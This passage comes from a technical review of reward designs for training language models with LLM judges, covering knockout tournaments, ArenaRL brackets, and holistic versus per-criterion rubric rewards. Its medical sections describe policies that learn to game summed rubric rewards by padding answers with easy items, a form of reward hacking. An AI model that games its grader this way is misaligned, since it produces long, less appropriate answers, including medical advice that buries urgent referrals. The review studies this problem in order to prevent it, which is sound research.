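The regrading also changes much of the original ranking. Per-criterion GRPO had the highest score of the runs with absolute rewards and now has the lowest of all the trained policies, six points below holistic GRPO. Its reports trailed the holistic run's by 9 points on readability, 8 on instruction following, and about 4 each on comprehensiveness and insight. The policy may have learned to write a passage for each criterion, because the training judge graded the criteria one at a time and never scored the report as a whole. Nobody has tested that explanation on these reports, and a single bad run would look the same.

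Running three tournaments per group scored best of the four repeat counts in the main evaluation, but third with a different evaluation judge. It led four tournaments by 5.95 points with the first judge and trailed by 4.35 with the second. Changing the judge therefore shifted the gap between these two tournament runs by more than ten points, over twice the lead that Yang and colleagues report for tournaments.

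They then repeated the Qwen3-30B grading three times. Each policy's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.09 points, and they conclude that the improvements are stable. The small deviations show that the judge grades the same policy nearly the same way each time. Retraining each policy from the start might have changed the scores by several points, which regrading cannot detect. Even the grading seems to vary more than the small deviations suggest. The policy trained with two tournaments averaged 41.45 over the three repeats, against 42.02 in the table, a difference of six standard deviations. In the repeats, the policy trained with three tournaments scored lowest of the four tournament counts, just below the policy trained with one.

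The regrading still has two limits. The second judge comes from the same developer as the first, so they may share preferences, and a format that trains the policy to satisfy those preferences would score well with both. Yang and colleagues regraded only the first checkpoint, but the 4.52-point lead comes from the second checkpoint.

### A smaller policy and a second training judge

Yang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison twice, once with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy and once with the original 7B policy but Qwen3-30B supplying the training rewards. All the tournaments here used matches of four.

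| Training reward | 3B policy, step 600 | 3B policy, step 1,100 | Second judge, step 600 | Second judge, step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 29.26 | 29.26 | 23.59 | 23.59 |
| Holistic scores, GRPO | 38.07 | 39.16 | 35.28 | 38.95 |
| Per-criterion scores, GRPO | 39.75 | 41.67 | 41.07 | 47.65 |
| 1 tournament | 42.05 | 45.88 | 45.88 | 51.65 |
| 2 tournaments | 42.81 | 48.82 | 49.77 | 49.28 |
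| 3 tournaments | 43.50 | 48.94 | 49.38 | 50.04 |
| 4 tournaments | 45.86 | 48.12 | 45.47 | 55.75 |

Every tournament run beat both GRPO runs at both checkpoints. By chance alone, the four tournament runs would take the top four of six places one time in 15 in a single experiment, and one time in 225 in both experiments. Together with the regrading, this makes it fairly safe to say that tournament rewards trained better policies than plain GRPO with absolute scores, at least on these queries and for judges of this kind.

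The size of the benefit is less certain. With the second judge, the leads at step 1,100 ranged from 1.63 points, for two tournaments over per-criterion GRPO, to 8.10 points. The effect of the number of repeats was again erratic. Two tournaments gave the highest of the four scores at step 600, the first checkpoint, and the lowest at step 1,100, while four tournaments went from the lowest to the highest.

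These experiments leave out GDPO and pairwise win rates, the two closest competitors in the main comparison, so they can't show whether tournaments keep their lead over either one. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that pairwise win rates did better than tournaments in training a model on chat and writing tasks.

The scores in this table aren't comparable with those in the earlier ones. The same untrained 7B policy gets 32.13 in the main evaluation, 23.59 here and 14.12 in the regrading, so the second judge's 55.75 doesn't show an improvement on the first judge's 55.09. Shao and colleagues tested more directly how much the training judge matters. They replaced GPT-4.1-mini with the much weaker Qwen3-8B as judge, and also used Qwen3-8B instead of GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the average over four benchmarks was only 1.3 points lower.

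### A medical benchmark

Yang and colleagues also tested the 7B policies on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of clinical questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the benchmark covers consultations, documentation and medical research, and about a third of its conversations come from doctors trying to make models fail. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, and the official score includes a correction for length.

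| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 47.26 |
| Per-criterion scores, GDPO | 48.21 |
| Per-criterion scores, Dr. GRPO | 49.31 |
| Holistic scores, Dr. GRPO | 49.98 |
| Holistic scores, GRPO | 50.39 |
| Per-criterion scores, GRPO | 50.55 |
| 4 tournaments | 51.05 |
| 1 tournament | 51.30 |
| 3 tournaments | 51.56 |
| Pairwise win rate | 51.69 |
| 2 tournaments | 52.54 |

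All the comparison formats beat all the absolute ones here too, but the gaps are small. The four-tournament setting beat per-criterion GRPO by half a point. Tournaments and pairwise win rates performed about equally: the two-tournament setting scored 0.85 points higher than pairwise win rates, and the other three tournament settings scored slightly lower.

The scale is again doubtful. The Decoder reports official scores of 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for physicians. At 47.26, an untrained 7B model would be nearly as good as GPT-5.4 and better than physicians, so these scores are meaningful only for comparing the eleven policies in the table.

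### How much the format reward could explain

The comparison formats also spread their rewards more widely than holistic scoring does. As the score-range calculation showed, a single layout failure can mask the quality scores in a holistic run but leave much of the quality signal intact in a tournament run. Some of the tournament's advantage over holistic GRPO could come from this wider spread rather than from comparing reports.

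The policy probably broke the layout fairly often at first, since Yang and colleagues mention that early rollouts vary in whether they follow the required format. But if layout failures were the main cause of the gap, it would probably have opened early and stopped growing as the policy learned the layout. Instead, the best tournament's lead over per-criterion GRPO grew from 9.49 points at step 600 to 13.89 at step 1,100. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because a run that learned little about quality in its first few hundred steps could keep falling behind.

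GDPO offers a second check because it normalizes layout separately from quality, which removes the imbalance. If the imbalance did serious damage, GDPO should have beaten per-criterion GRPO from the beginning. At step 600, GDPO was 2.18 points behind in the main evaluation but 9.31 points ahead in the regrading. Even a consistent lead would have been hard to interpret, because GDPO also normalizes every criterion separately, which could itself help or hurt.

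One more training run could show why the tournaments did better. It would use holistic scores but rescale them within each group so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0, as in the tournament. If this run caught up with the tournaments, the range of the rewards would explain their lead; if it didn't, the judge's comparisons would.

The layout problem matters much less for tournaments and pairwise win rates, because both spread their rewards widely. A real difference between those two would more likely come from the extra weight a knockout gives to the top report.

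### What happened in the sanitation group

Yang and colleagues end with the sanitation query used throughout to explain the formats. It comes from step 451 of a run with two knockouts per group. They present it as evidence that the tournament separates good reports from weaker ones, because Report A received the maximum reward and Report B the minimum.

The points tell a less tidy story. Report A's 3 points were the highest total in the group, so, as noted earlier, the winner of each knockout must have lost its opening match in the other:

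| Report | First knockout | Second knockout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the first | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Winner of the second | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Report B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At least two reports therefore shared the maximum reward. Report A may have won one of the two knockout tournaments, but it could also have received the maximum without winning either, by losing in the final of one (2 points) and in the semifinal of the other (1 point), for a total of 3 points.

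With a consistent judge, the highest total would have been 6. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce a highest total of 3 in about 24 percent of groups. A few errors in important matches would also be enough to produce that total, so the actual judge was not necessarily guessing. Its temperature was 0, so the contradictions probably came from the new pairings and the order of the reports in the prompts.

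Yang and colleagues attribute the two rewards to Report A's coherence and Report B's awkward wording. This is their own interpretation, because the prompt told the judge to return only the winner's number, without an explanation. The points also don't show whether A and B were ever compared with each other. Report B lost two opening matches, perhaps because of its wording or because it faced strong opponents.

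This is one group from one training step, so it doesn't show how often the judge contradicts itself, but the totals from a whole run would. With two knockouts per group, the share of groups with a 6-point report measures how often both tournaments have the same winner. That share would be 100 percent for a consistent judge and 12.5 percent for a judge that picked winners at random.

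## Which tournament bracket to use: the ArenaRL experiments

Yang and colleagues drew their tournaments at random and repeated them to reduce the effect of lucky draws. Four months earlier, in January 2026, Zhang and colleagues had addressed the same problem differently with ArenaRL, in which the judge first gives every rollout a provisional rank and a program uses those ranks to set the pairings. They compared this bracket with four other designs, then used it to train agents for travel planning, web research and writing.

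### A noise test on one query

ArenaRL's case against scoring each rollout separately starts with the noise test described earlier. In that test, repeated scores for one rollout varied about as much as the scores of different rollouts in a single round. The test covered one group of rollouts for a single query.

The result is more extreme than it sounds, because the differences within a single round already include noise. If the judge's errors are independent of quality, the variances add up:

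$$\sigma_{\text{observed}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2.$$

If real differences and noise each had a standard deviation of 0.03, the scores from a single round would have a standard deviation of 0.042. If the observed figure is only 0.03, noise accounts for all of it, so the judge's scores show hardly any consistent difference between these rollouts. Comparing the rollouts directly might reveal differences that the scores missed. But the rollouts may also have been equally good, in which case a tournament would rank them only by noise.

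One query can't show how common this is. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested more broadly and attributed 44.7 percent of the variance in judges' scores to noise on the same question. The rest came from differences between questions, which don't help GRPO because all the rollouts in a group answer the same question.

Comparisons are noisy too, though Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat their test with them. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then ran the identical set-up again at temperature 0. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2 percent of the prompts.

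Averaging several scores would also reduce the noise. ArenaRL's bracket takes 28 judge calls for eight rollouts, enough to score each rollout three times, which would cut independent noise by 42 percent. The study has no baseline that averages repeated scores.

### What the judge reads

ArenaRL's judge reads two rollouts side by side, including the reasoning steps, the tool calls and the final answer. For a research task, it grades each rollout from 0 to 10 on seven criteria. Three concern the process (the research plan, the use of tools, and how well the searches cover the question) and four concern the answer (relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity). The process counts for 50 percent of the total in research tasks, 60 percent in travel planning and 40 percent in writing, and the answer makes up the rest.

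The paper describes this as a check on the logic of the agent's reasoning, but under the travel prompt the judge grades the process only on the actual tool calls, and under the research prompt only on the plan and the use of tools.

The judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and the program adds each rollout's two scores. Suppose two rollouts deserve 7.0 and 7.3, and the judge gives whichever it reads first an extra half point. The weaker rollout wins 7.5 to 7.3 when it comes first and loses 7.0 to 7.8 when it comes second. The totals are 14.5 and 15.1, so the better rollout wins.

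### Five ways to organize the comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested these designs, here with the number of comparisons for a group of eight:

- **All against all (28 comparisons).** The program ranks rollouts by their share of wins.
- **One anchor (7).** The policy writes one rollout by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely next token. The judge compares the other seven with this anchor, and the program ranks all eight by the scores they receive.
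- **Swiss system (12).** In each of three rounds, rollouts with the same record of wins and losses meet. The ranking depends on wins, then on how many wins a rollout's opponents had.
- **Double elimination (14).** A rollout drops out after its second loss. The opening draw is random.
- **Seeded single elimination (14).** Seven comparisons with the anchor produce a provisional ranking, and a knockout with seven matches follows.

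Seeding is meant to stop good rollouts from eliminating each other early. With eight rollouts numbered from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), a random draw can pair 1 with 2 in the opening round. Rollout 2 then loses and finishes no higher than fifth, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose the bracket is seeded and the anchor is rollout 4. The judge compares the others with it and makes one mistake, scoring rollout 2 slightly above rollout 1. Rollout 2 becomes the top seed and rollout 1 the second seed. ArenaRL's bracket has seeds 1, 8, 3 and 6 in one half and seeds 2, 7, 4 and 5 in the other. The two best rollouts therefore can't meet before the final, where rollout 1 wins, correcting the mistake.

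The protection depends on roughly correct seeds. If the best rollout is the top seed, the second-best loses to it in the opening round when seeded eighth, and in the semifinal when seeded third or sixth. Ties can also undo some of the benefit, because the published algorithm advances the first rollout in a match only if its score is strictly higher. If an opening-round match is tied, the lower seed advances.

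### From places to advantages

Yang and colleagues use a rollout's points as its reward, but ArenaRL uses only its final place. If rollout $i$ finishes in place $k_i$ out of $K$, its reward is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{k_i - 1}{K - 1}.$$

These rewards equal the win rates that a consistent judge would produce, so the advantages have the same even spacing and do not weight the winner as heavily as knockout points do. In the random draw above, rollout 2, the second-best in the group, would get an advantage of −0.22 for fifth place instead of +1.09 for second, so the policy would move away from it.

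A knockout among eight rollouts fully determines only first and second place. The program orders the two losing semifinalists, and the four rollouts that lost their opening matches, by adding up the scores they received in all their comparisons, including the one with the anchor. ArenaRL therefore still relies on numerical scores for much of its ranking. These scores may be steadier than ordinary separate scores, because the judge sees a second rollout when giving them and the program adds up at least four of them.

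### Which design trained the best agent

Zhang and colleagues claim that seeded elimination estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing every pair. They didn't compare the rankings themselves, though. They trained an agent with each design and measured how often its travel plans beat stored plans from strong commercial models. The test set, Open-Travel, has 50 queries for each of five subtasks. One of them, Search, asks for places near a given location. The last two columns separate it from the other four:

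| Design | Average win rate (%) | Search | Other four subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| One anchor | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| All against all | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

The averages support seeded elimination, which came within 0.4 points of all against all with half the comparisons, but its entire advantage comes from Search. On the other four subtasks, it did slightly worse than every other design, though the differences are too small to mean much. Even on all 250 queries, an average win rate has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of test queries alone.

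The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of seeding, because it has no single-elimination run with a random draw. Double elimination used a random draw, but its bracket differs from that of seeded elimination too.

Group size affected the win rate more than the choice of bracket did. With seeded elimination, the average win rate was 20.8 percent with two rollouts per group, 32.5 percent with eight and 41.8 percent with 16. Between eight and 16 rollouts, the win rate on Search fell from 69.9 to 66.1 percent, while the average on the other four subtasks rose from 23.2 to 35.7 percent.

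Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, measured the agreement between rankings more directly. They ranked eight models on four benchmarks, using a seeded knockout, separate scores and a comparison of every pair. Their seeds came from a judge that ranked all eight answers in one call. The rank correlation with all-pairs judging (1 means the same order) was:

| Benchmark | Seeded knockout | Separate scores |
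|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| BFCL-v2 (tool use) | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Separate scores came closer on three of the four. These rankings combine results from many tasks, which averages out much of the noise in individual verdicts. GRPO needs a ranking for each query, and agreement on those rankings is probably lower for both methods.

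Zhang and colleagues call all against all the gold standard, but it is still one judge's ranking, so a bracket that reproduces it perfectly with fewer comparisons also reproduces that judge's biases. *BracketRank* (2026) shows that more comparisons don't always help. On a standard set of search queries with human relevance labels, single elimination ranked documents better overall than double elimination, and all against all did clearly worse. The Swiss system has done better in other tests than in ArenaRL's. In *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks nine models by their jokes, a Swiss schedule with a third of the pairs gave nearly the same agreement between two judges as the full schedule (0.86 versus 0.89).

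### Results against GRPO and GSPO

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base first on example rollouts, then with reinforcement learning. The baselines were GRPO and GSPO, a variant that limits each update by whole answer instead of by token. Both scored each answer separately for the reward. The models were tested on Open-Travel, Open-DeepResearch (100 research queries) and three writing benchmarks. Results are win rates against stored answers for Open-Travel and Open-DeepResearch, and scores out of 100 for the writing benchmarks.

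| Training | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | Finished research reports | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% | 80.3 |

On travel planning, ArenaRL more than doubled the win rate reached with the examples alone, while GRPO didn't improve it and GSPO added less than a point. ArenaRL's larger groups can't explain all of its gain, since it reached a win rate of 32.5 with groups of eight.

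The research win rates count only finished reports, so GRPO's 25.2 percent is based on just 17 reports. Across all 100 queries, GRPO won about 4, the model trained only on examples about 5, and ArenaRL about 64. Most of ArenaRL's lead comes from finishing more reports. Zhang and colleagues attribute the unfinished reports to the long example rollouts, which taught the model to search until it had no room left for an answer.

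Bunched scores don't explain this failure well. They are a problem when all the rollouts are good, but here two-thirds of the model's attempts had no usable answer before reinforcement learning. If failures were spread evenly over the training queries, about 95 percent of groups of eight would contain both finished and unfinished rollouts, and low scores for the unfinished ones would have trained the model to finish. GRPO made the problem worse, so the way its reward treated unfinished rollouts may matter more than the judge's ability to tell good reports apart.

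*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gives some evidence that comparison itself helps. It added two baselines that base rewards on comparisons. One compares each answer with a randomly chosen reference, and the other uses win rates from all pairs. Models trained with these baselines finished 88 and 96 percent of their reports, against 17 to 23 percent for three methods that score each answer separately. All five started from example rollouts and used the same judge model.

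### What the scoring baselines didn't see

ArenaRL differed from GRPO and GSPO in what the judge read as well as in the reward format. All three used the same judge model, but ArenaRL's judge read the plan and the tool calls, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO scored only the final answer.

The mismatch favors ArenaRL in the evaluation, because three of the seven criteria on Open-DeepResearch concern the process, and only ArenaRL was rewarded for those in training. Its lead over GRPO was 42.5 points on those three criteria and 36.5 on the four about the answer. The process rewards could also explain part of the lead on the answer criteria, since an agent rewarded for good searches may also write better answers.

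A fair test would score each rollout separately with its plan and tool calls in view. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test on mathematics and science problems. When all attempts at a problem were right, or all were wrong, a judge read the full reasoning and either scored each attempt or compared every pair. Comparison gave an average of 53.5 over six benchmarks, and separate scoring gave 51.3. This 2.2-point lead is far smaller than ArenaRL's, but the tasks and scales differ too much to say how much of ArenaRL's gain came from showing the judge the plan and tool calls.

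The evaluation is also linked to training because Qwen3-Max supplied ArenaRL's rewards and was one of the two evaluation judges, alongside Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take the evaluation's 73.9 percent agreement with people as a sign that the policy hadn't merely learned to match its judge's preferences. But with agreement at that level, some of the gain could still come from those preferences.

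ArenaRL's showcase example contains an error that such a judge could miss. A user wants a two-day hiking trip near Chengdu for at most 600 yuan per person. The trained agent looks up the sights one by one and plans a route through them, which the earlier model didn't do. It then gives a total cost of 460 to 610 yuan, but the items it lists add up to between 560 and 860 yuan.

The writing benchmarks are a better check because they score the finished text. ArenaRL beat GRPO by 6.7 points there, and GSPO was ahead on only one of ten parts, question answering. The training judge still read the model's reasoning, so this test removes the mismatch only from the evaluation.

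*ArenaFlow* also tested the research agents on DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini-2.5-Pro grades only the final report and had no part in training. GRPO scored 28.6, all-pairs win rates 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. On the benchmark's scale, GRPO's reports earned about 40 percent as many points as the reference reports, and ArenaRL's about 60 percent. This is the best evidence that ArenaRL's gains on research extend beyond its own judge and criteria. It is weaker evidence about the bracket, because the other two runs started from example rollouts and this ArenaRL run did not. That difference may also explain why a knockout beat the all-pairs method it was designed to approximate.

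## Holistic against per-criterion rewards in training

In Yang and colleagues' GRPO runs on research tasks, whether holistic or per-criterion scoring performed better depended on which judge evaluated the results. Experiments in medicine, science and writing compare the formats more closely. Some keep the criteria fixed and change only how they convert the judge's verdicts into a reward.

### Early results in medicine and science

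In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science questions. The policy answered each question 16 times, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Either o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote the rubrics while shown a reference answer, averaging 7.5 criteria per question. The per-criterion reward was a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts, and the holistic reward was a single rating from 1 to 10.

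They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Scores in percent:

| Training reward | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Holistic, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Per-criterion, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6 | 33.3 |
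| Per-criterion, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Holistic, rubrics by o3-mini | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Holistic, rubrics by GPT-4o | 31.9 | 36.6 |

Holistic scoring beat per-criterion scoring in all four comparisons, by 2 to 6 points. In medicine, per-criterion scoring with o3-mini's rubrics was hardly better than using no rubric. The science results are less reliable, because the test has only 198 questions and four evaluations of the same policy had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points.

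Besides changing who combines the criteria, the comparison also changed the grading scale. The holistic judge chose from ten grades, while the per-criterion judge could only say yes or no. The pitfall criteria may have caused a further problem. The formula assumes positive wording, but the prompt for writing rubrics calls for many pitfalls to begin with "Does not mention". One medical example describes an answer that doesn't mention the risk of correcting a patient's blood acidity too quickly. If the formula gave that criterion a positive weight, an answer would earn points for leaving out the warning, whereas a holistic judge could recognize the omission as a fault.

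This could matter because pitfalls carry about 15 percent of the available points in the medical rubrics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated rewards, cites an experiment in which reversed criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

Gunjal and colleagues attribute the lead of holistic scoring to the judge's ability to balance the criteria for each question. Their tests suggest that the lead didn't depend on the importance labels. In the first version of the paper, a policy trained with holistic scores got 37.2 percent when the judge saw the labels and 37.6 percent when it didn't. A later version changes the score without labels to 38.8 percent and raises the pitfall weight in the per-criterion formula from 0.8 to 0.9.

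### Better coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it uses identically worded criteria under several reward formulas. It trains three policies for each formula. The main policy, Qwen3-4B, trained for 300 steps on medical questions with 20 to 30 criteria each. The training judge, Doubao-mini, reads the whole rubric in one call and answers yes or no on every criterion, whereas Yang and colleagues' judge used a separate call for each criterion. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding up verdicts without the effect of reading criteria in isolation.

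The experimenters measured rubric coverage and appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the score on HealthBench criteria written for the particular question, such as whether an answer mentions a certain symptom. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training on summed criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, and made answers almost four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. Under one of them, a response fails if its referral is so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

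A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers on both measures. Physicians wrote the criteria but didn't grade these answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had graded, the model agreed with them slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on balanced F1, a measure of agreement). It was weakest on criteria about how complex a response should be, which matter here because the trained policy writes so much.

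Appropriateness also fell under other judges, but by different amounts, dropping 19 points when GPT-5.6-luna graded the answers and 8 points with Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge. Two judges also compared answers without a rubric. DeepSeek chose the untrained policy's answer in 66 percent of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94 percent.

### Why easy criteria win

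One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria are worth 233 points in total. Listing the urgent warning signs earns 10 points and requires medical knowledge. Stating that the pain began after a car accident earns 8 points, which the policy can collect by repeating the patient's question.

In a weighted sum, high scores on easy criteria can offset low scores on hard ones, so the simplest way to raise the reward is to add more easy items.

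To test this incentive, the experimenters edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded the change in reward, in points out of 100. "Grouped" means the judge credits a group of the original criteria only if the answer satisfies every criterion in the group. ProRubric is the paper's own method, described below.

| Edit | Summed | Holistic | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
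| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Only the summed reward gives much credit for naming an item, and it doesn't penalize the needless test. Deleting the key advice lowers the reward only slightly in every format. Holistic scoring and grouping therefore seem to help mainly by giving less credit for padding, and they don't make the most important recommendation count for much more.

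### What the controls rule out

The next table compares the trained 4B policies. A KL penalty discourages a policy from drifting away from the untrained policy, and a larger coefficient makes the penalty stronger.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Summed criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Summed, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
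| Summed, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Summed, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Summed, KL penalty of 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Holistic | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

Length alone doesn't explain the loss. Halving the limit made answers 42 percent shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points. Holistic scoring raised it by 10.7 points with answers nearly as long as before.

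Reweighting the criteria also left appropriateness about the same. The experimenters tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests. The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but largely by keeping the policy close to where it started.

The training questions alone don't explain the drop in appropriateness. A model trained to imitate example answers from the same source scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained policy. Those examples were the best of six by rubric score, so selecting the highest-scoring answer from a small set did not lower appropriateness, but hundreds of steps of training against the summed score did.

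Changing the evaluation judge left the policies' ranking mostly unchanged. But every reinforcement learning run used the same training judge, so the study can't show whether a stronger one would have prevented the loss.

With the criteria unchanged, holistic scoring recovered 38 percent of the lost appropriateness and grouping recovered 32 percent. Results also varied less with holistic scoring, whose three policies scored 36.6, 36.7 and 36.8, than with grouping, whose policies ranged from 31.9 to 38.8. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 after training on summed criteria, but only to 47.6 after training on holistic scores, which recovered 55 percent of the loss.

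Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) had found the same reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Judges with a rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without one preferred the base model. They attributed this to rubrics that leave out important kinds of failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points to a different cause, on the evidence that changing the formula helps even when the rubric stays the same.

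One of its own experiments supports both explanations. The experimenters added a single criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with summed criteria, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.7 to 44.1 with holistic scoring. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the new criterion is nearly the same as what the evaluation measures. Even so, missing criteria and the summing of verdicts both seem to contribute, and fixing both works better than fixing only one.

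### Making criteria hold together

ProRubric, short for protocol-level rubrics, changes the rubric before training:

1. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of the task.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.
3. It adds a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.
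4. Each group gets the total weight of its criteria.

During training, the judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group. If $q_i$ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the weight of group $k$, the idealized reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

The product is 1 only if the answer complies with every criterion in the group.

This changes which improvement increases the reward most. Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria accounts for 59 of the 233 points. The policy satisfies two of them 90 percent of the time and the third 20 percent of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, a gain of 10 percentage points on any of the three adds 0.008 to the expected reward. Under the product, the same gain adds 0.021 for the hard criterion and only 0.005 for an easy one.

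ProRubric prevents compensation within a group of criteria, but it adds the group scores together, so one group can still compensate for another. For the car accident, the groups are emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that presents the injuries as non-urgent loses the emergency points but can still earn the other 174, or 75 percent of the total.

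In medicine, ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over summed criteria with the 4B policy and by 16.3 with the 8B policy. Its answers were still less appropriate and much longer than the untrained policy's. With both policies limited to 2,048 tokens, ProRubric's answers won 83 percent of the decided pairs judged by DeepSeek.

These results don't show that grouping beats a plain holistic score. The two were level on appropriateness with the 4B policy, and holistic scoring was slightly ahead with the 8B policy (47.6 against 45.8). ProRubric best balanced coverage (30.5) and appropriateness (48.0) with a KL penalty of 0.01, but the study has no holistic run with that penalty.

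Larger groups of criteria also give the policy less to learn from. Merging the whole rubric into one yes-or-no verdict gave all eight answers the same reward in about two-thirds of the answer groups. Appropriateness was no lower than with ProRubric, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

A stricter alternative is to make the whole reward depend on the essential criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. With a model that answers questions about images, their method beat training on checks of the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. But the method also changed the rubric, how individual criteria were checked and how scores were scaled, so the gain can't be credited to this rule. For research reports, the rule could be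 too strict early in training, when all eight reports may omit the same essential component and tie at zero.

### Where the loss was smaller or absent

The loss of appropriateness was specific to certain kinds of task. To compare domains, DeepSeek graded answers on four general criteria: whether they address the main request first, fit the user's situation, avoid needless material and separate established claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change from the untrained 4B policy, averaged over three training runs:

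| Domain | Summed criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Answers in the writing domain improved under both rewards, and two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy in nearly every decided pair. This may be partly because naming a rubric item adds little reward in that domain. In science it added none on average, because the criteria ask for things like a derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning a term. But adding correct, unrequested material raised the summed reward in all four domains, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not establish why writing improved anyway. The rubrics also differ in length, with about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other three domains.

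Holistic scoring helped less in science than in medicine. In science, it beat summed criteria by 0.5 to 3.2 points across three runs, while ProRubric's average lead was 7.5 points. In dialogue, holistic scoring led by 5 to 6 points, close to ProRubric's result. Combining several technical requirements into one number may be harder for a judge than deciding whether a medical answer is sensible.

In science, whether answers got worse depends on the judge. In 300 comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek preferred the policy trained on summed criteria 262 times, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy in 90 percent of the pairs it could decide. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges valued these qualities differently.

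This disagreement matters for research agents because users often want thorough reports. ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, scores how much of the expected content an answer covers. Summed criteria raised the 4B policy's score from 51.8 to 62.9, while ProRubric reached 61.1. The ProRubric policy's answers sometimes left out less common methods that the summed-criteria policy listed. The medical results are therefore a warning about padding and buried conclusions, but they don't show how large a loss to expect in research reports.

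### Turning verdicts into numbers

Per-criterion rewards can also do badly because of the numbers that represent the verdicts. Fan and colleagues use a judge's probabilities of answering yes and no to calculate a score for each criterion:

$$D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

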